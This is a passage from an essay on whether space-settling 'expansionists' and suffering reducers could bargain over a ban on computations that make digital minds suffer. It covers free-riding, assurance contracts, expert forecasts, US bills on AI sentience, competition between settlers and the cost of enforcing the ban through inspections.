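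This precaution can go too far. Mogensen cites Michael Huemer's objection that views with lexical priorities lead to absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. If any chance of agony matters more than any amount of boredom or bliss, a suffering reducer would have to oppose a paradise that carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of agony. To bargain at all, she has to decide which risks are small enough to accept. An occasional dull hour is so far from agony that the ban probably wouldn't need to cover it.

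Strong negative utilitarians would think she had settled for far too little. By their count, the two sets of computers together produce 11 billion units of suffering an hour, and a ban on agony would remove only 1 billion of them. They should still welcome that ban, but they would go on to ask for the other 10 billion to be prevented too, and expansionists would want a great deal in return for not creating a trillion mostly happy minds.

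Pearce's gradients of bliss suggest a deal that requires smaller concessions. If engineers learned to raise the boring hours to zero without changing anything else, a classical utilitarian would value the trillion minds at +990 billion an hour instead of +980 billion, and the strong negative utilitarian would have no objection left. He would do better to devote his stars to that research than to trade them to expansionists for a promise not to create the minds.

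## Why shared dislike of suffering may not produce a ban

Research into painless minds would benefit everyone who dislikes suffering, whoever funded it, so each of them has a reason to let others fund it. Each also has a reason to let others be the ones who give up painful programs. Two expansionists who hate suffering and know what causes it can therefore both keep causing it. So a ban could change what happens even if everyone who signs it already agrees that suffering is bad.

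### Free-riding

A moral public good is an outcome that many people value on moral grounds and that benefits all of them no matter who pays for it. Examples include relieving distant poverty and ending factory farming. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why people may fail to provide such a good even when they all want it.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Forethought calls the second option "consensium". Each owner values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001, so without an agreement she chooses the simulations. But if all the owners chose consensium, the million galaxies together would be worth 1,000 to each of them.

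Suppose everyone but one owner has switched to consensium. If she switches too, she gets 1,000. If she keeps her simulations, she gets 999.999 from the other galaxies and 1 from her own, for a total of 1,000.999. She does slightly better by free-riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. The other owners can reason the same way, and if they all keep their simulations, each ends up with 1.

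In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. They can buy basics such as food, simulations of themselves, and consensium, all at $1 a unit. A person who buys *x* basics and *y* simulations, in a world with *g* units of consensium, has a utility of

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Because of the square root, each extra unit of basics adds less than the one before. A simulation adds 5 billion times as much as a unit of consensium.

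Acting alone, she buys basics until another dollar spent on them would add no more utility than the 0.025 she gets from a dollar of simulations. She reaches that point at $400 and spends the other $9,600 on simulations, for a utility of 20 + 240 = 260. If everyone agrees to contribute equally to consensium, each dollar she contributes comes with a dollar from every other person. Together these dollars buy $10 billion of consensium, which adds 0.05 to her utility, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. She therefore cuts her basics to $100 and contributes $9,900, which raises her utility to 10 + 495 = 505.

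| Who decides | Basics | Simulations of themselves | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person who broke the agreement while everyone else kept it would have a utility of about 755, so the temptation to cheat is strong.

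A ban on suffering can work in the same way. Suppose a million expansionists each use a painful algorithm in their own galaxy, and each would lose the output of one star by switching to a painless one. Each would give up a thousandth of a star to end the suffering in any one galaxy, including her own. An expansionist who switches alone loses a star for something she values at a thousandth of one, so she keeps the painful algorithm. If a ban made all million switch, she would still lose one star, but she would get an outcome worth 1,000 stars to her, leaving her 999 stars better off. Suffering reducers shouldn't have to compensate her for accepting the ban, but they may have to help bring it about.

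If one person with the same values owned all the galaxies, she would lose a million stars by switching and gain a benefit worth only 1,000 stars to her. The ban is therefore more likely if power is widely shared, provided the owners can make a binding agreement.

People who share a dislike of suffering could try an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If it requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If 90% is enough, everyone can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and gets at least $9 of value, yet the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.001%, each signer would get $900 of value for $1 if the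 contract succeeded, but its chance of success is about 0.001%.

Free-riding could even destroy the parties' shared dislike of suffering. Forethought points out that people with advanced technology could alter their own minds to stop caring about a moral public good. Whoever designed the contract would then have no reason to ask them to contribute. If every expansionist did this to avoid giving up a star, the painful algorithms would keep running without anyone objecting.

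Forethought thinks the best solution is a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and a government could forbid painful algorithms in much the same way. Some people might also cooperate voluntarily if they took their own decisions as evidence of what similar people would do. Suppose an owner thinks that if she switches to painless algorithms, each of the other owners is 1% more likely to switch too. She then expects about 10,000 more painless galaxies, worth 10 stars to her, in return for one star. Her choice doesn't cause anyone else's, so this argument will persuade only people who think such evidence is a reason to act.

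These examples assume that people give more when their sacrifice achieves more. Forethought concedes that many people seem to spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, however effective those causes are. An expansionist who always gives 2% of her resources would refuse a ban that took 3%, even if a million others signed it. People may also prefer to cooperate on something else. A nationalist who values national benefit 100 times as much as consensium does better by cooperating with a billion nationalists from her country than with 10 billion people worldwide. Similarly, expansionists who all dislike suffering might pool their resources to explore space instead, because they care about that more.

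### Parties who don't care

Some owners may not mind suffering at all, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who do mind could compensate them for stopping. Suppose 900,000 of the million owners are indifferent and 100,000 dislike suffering as before. Each indifferent owner would give up her algorithm for slightly more than one star. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, the minority could compensate all the indifferent owners with less than a ten-billionth of what it owns.

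Together, the 100,000 owners would give up 100 stars for each galaxy made painless, which is an excellent trade for them. Each owner's share is only a thousandth of a star, but she would still rather the others gave up theirs. The minority has to overcome this free-riding before it can offer stars to anyone else. Expansionists who dislike suffering would be among those offering stars, because the indifferent owners are the ones making the concession.

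The minority also needs enough power to make an offer. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people control the future, those with the best moral views may not be among them. The suffering minds can't make an offer themselves. Shulman and Bostrom object to moral theories that weight people by their bargaining power, because such theories come close to "might makes right" and don't guide people who want to help the powerless.

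Great wealth may not make people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they would earn $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people who own galaxies, but it suggests that they might not spend even a little on painless algorithms without being asked.

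Factory farming is stronger evidence that people can dislike suffering and still pay for it. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. By 2025, they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, who estimate that about 200 million chickens are killed each day. In a survey of 67 experts reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), one worry was that people who condemn conditions on factory farms often keep eating the meat. West, in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, expects people to make a small effort to prevent suffering, but the effort made for chickens has been far too small.

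Some of these meat-eaters may care about animal suffering but free-ride on others' efforts to reduce it. A shopper who buys higher-welfare eggs pays the whole extra cost herself and improves the lives of very few hens. Someone who doesn't buy them for that reason might still vote for a law that made everyone do so. If many shoppers are like this, their purchases understate their support for a ban. But the industry has grown for decades in countries where people can vote, so their concern is probably weak in many cases.

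Digital minds might do better than chickens because they could argue for themselves. However, some of the experts expect companies to train them not to claim feelings or rights, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think engineers could design minds that never complain. If such minds suffered, people would find their suffering even easier to ignore than that of chickens.

### Forecasts and legal proposals

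Caviola and Saad asked their experts to imagine the world ten years after somebody creates the first digital mind, defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median expert expected 50% of citizens to think digital minds should have basic protection from harm, and 30% to think they should have civil rights such as owning themselves. Most expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can be helped or harmed. A fifth thought the total welfare of digital minds would be negative, though the median answer was slightly positive. These figures are guesses, and Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important. But even a public that dislikes suffering may be too divided to pass a ban if half of it sees no need to protect digital minds.

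Caviola and Saad also asked the experts about a moratorium on creating any digital minds until 2040, telling them to ignore the difficulty of enforcing it. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 experts thought it a bad idea. A moratorium would stop happy minds as well as suffering ones, but an expansionist who hopes to fill space for billions of years would lose very little by waiting until 2040. Some experts worried that the moratorium might become permanent, which would prevent the future the expansionist wants.

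In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds. Since then, several American legislators have proposed laws about AI sentience, mostly to deny it. Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026) reports that a Missouri Senate committee considered a bill to declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from becoming spouses or company directors. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a 9–0 vote in March to advance Missouri's House bill on AI "nonsentience". Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* describes a similar proposal in Ohio. A Hawaii bill, whose text appears on Civil Beat, would stop companies from presenting a chatbot to a child as sentient, whether or not it is.

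None of these bills would restrict the creation of minds that can suffer. A law declaring every AI non-sentient could even make a later ban harder to apply, because a company could cite it to argue that its programs don't suffer. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes a broader federal proposal from September 2026, but its sponsors want to prevent machines that humans can't control. The proposal might prevent some suffering minds by accident, but people could still create less capable ones.

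### Competition between settlers

Some of the experts feared that countries that refused a moratorium would get ahead of those that kept it. Settlers could face the same problem in space. Suppose two groups want to fill it with happy minds, but only one, the humane group, objects to causing suffering in the process. If methods that cause suffering help ships leave sooner or travel faster, the other group will use them at once, while the humane group looks for alternatives. The other group then reaches more stars, and its descendants may inherit its values. After enough time, people who care little about suffering could control most of space even if nobody changed their mind.

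A small advantage could decide who gets a galaxy if whoever reaches it first keeps it. A ship travelling close to the speed of light would take about 10 million years to reach a galaxy 10 million light-years away. A ship that was 1% slower would arrive about 100,000 years later, after the galaxy had been taken.

The humane settlers could answer that they will race first and deal with suffering when they arrive, since a ban on what people run in settled galaxies need not slow any ship. This reply works if the painful programs are entertainments or historical simulations, but some painful subroutines might help to design the ships or plan the route. Settlers who postpone the question might also stop caring about it on the way. And if they join the faster group hoping to make it more careful, its leaders may push them out for holding it back.

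Concern for suffering might even help a society expand. Religious communities spend time and money on worship, yet many have grown. A society that tolerates criticism and corrects its mistakes may learn faster, and the same habits may improve its morals. Factory farming makes this optimism hard to accept, since the societies that learned fastest also developed it.

The strength of the selection depends mostly on whether painless methods are slower. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push digital workers' wages towards subsistence, and to encourage owners to erase minds often and replace them with more productive ones. But they also think engineers could spare digital minds much of the suffering that evolution gave us. Competition might therefore produce workers who don't suffer, even though they live briefly and own nothing. In that case, humane settlers would give up little speed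 by refusing painful programs.

A ban could increase suffering if it bound only humane expansionists, because rivals who still used painful methods would have an advantage over them. A ban that bound everyone would remove that advantage. Suppose that without a ban, humane expansionists and their indifferent rivals would each settle 500 galaxies, with 10 units of suffering in each humane galaxy and 100 in each rival one, for a total of 55,000. If the humane expansionists accept a complete ban and lose 60 galaxies to their rivals as a result, the total rises to 56,000, all of it in the rivals' 560 galaxies. The ban reduces suffering only if they lose fewer than 50 galaxies. Someone who wants to reduce suffering should therefore care at least as much about who signs the ban as about how strict it is.

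### Insurance against a change of values

Values can also change without competition. Suppose all expansionists today would remove all suffering from their computers without being asked, but there is a 10% chance that their successors will stop caring and create 1,000 units of suffering. Without a ban, the expected amount of suffering is 100 units. If a ban would restrain those successors half the time, the expected amount falls to 50, even though the ban changes nothing that today's expansionists do.

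Expansionists who fear the same change have their own reason to want this insurance. They would lose some flexibility, because their successors might discover a project well worth a little suffering. The ban would also have to survive attempts to repeal it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts, but they also worry that early decisions might become permanent and rule out the best futures. If today's negotiators misunderstood which computations involve suffering, such a contract could permanently forbid harmless programs and allow painful ones.

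The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises an Oklahoma bill for a similar reason. The bill would prohibit the state from recognising AI systems as persons, and it sets no date for reconsidering that rule. The article suggests a ten-year sunset clause, under which the law would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Alternatively, the law could require legislators to review it if a scientific body found that our understanding of AI minds had changed.

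A sunset clause would be a bad choice for a suffering ban meant as insurance, since the ban would lapse just when people stopped caring enough to renew it. It would work better for expansionists and suffering reducers to agree on a permanent ban and have a standing committee revise the list of computations it covers. The United Kingdom has a similar committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. The weak point would be appointments, because successors who wanted to run painful programs could choose members who would find that none of the programs suffer.

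### What enforcement takes from expansionists

An expansionist with no use for painful programs loses nothing by promising not to run them, but she would give up privacy by letting inspectors into her computers to check. They could see her research, her private conversations and, if her friends are digital, her friends' minds. The inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine, which forgets everything except crimes, would protect some of her privacy, but she would still have to trust whoever built it.

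To enforce a ban, inspectors would have to watch powerful computers continuously or control what the hardware could run. Occasional inspections would miss too much. If inspectors checked a random 1% of computers each year, a painful program that ran for a century would have about a 37% chance of escaping detection. A short program, such as a fast ancestor simulation, would almost always escape.

Distance makes enforcement more intrusive. If inspectors found a forbidden program in a galaxy 10 million light-years away, their report would take 10 million years to reach home, and a reply would take just as long. So every expedition would have to bring inspectors with the power to overrule the settlers. People who left home to govern themselves might find this much worse than giving up programs that involve suffering. They might also reasonably fear that anyone able to stop all those programs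 could stop any other program too.

The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were unsure how much even a moratorium until 2040 would cost to enforce, and some thought it might drive research underground, where safety standards would be lower. A weakly enforced ban on suffering computations could likewise drive them underground. Honest expansionists would submit to inspections, while the people most likely to run painful programs would hide them.

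For expansionists who dislike suffering, accepting inspections may therefore be a larger concession than accepting the ban itself. Suffering reducers can also more easily trust that it is a real concession, because few people would let outsiders search their computers without being asked. But expansionists have some reason to want inspections too, since these would catch free-riders and indifferent rivals. Suppose an expansionist would lose money and privacy worth 50 stars to her if she accepted inspections, and catching the others is worth 30 stars to her. She would promise to follow the ban without getting anything in return, but suffering reducers would have to offer her at least 20 stars to let the inspectors in.
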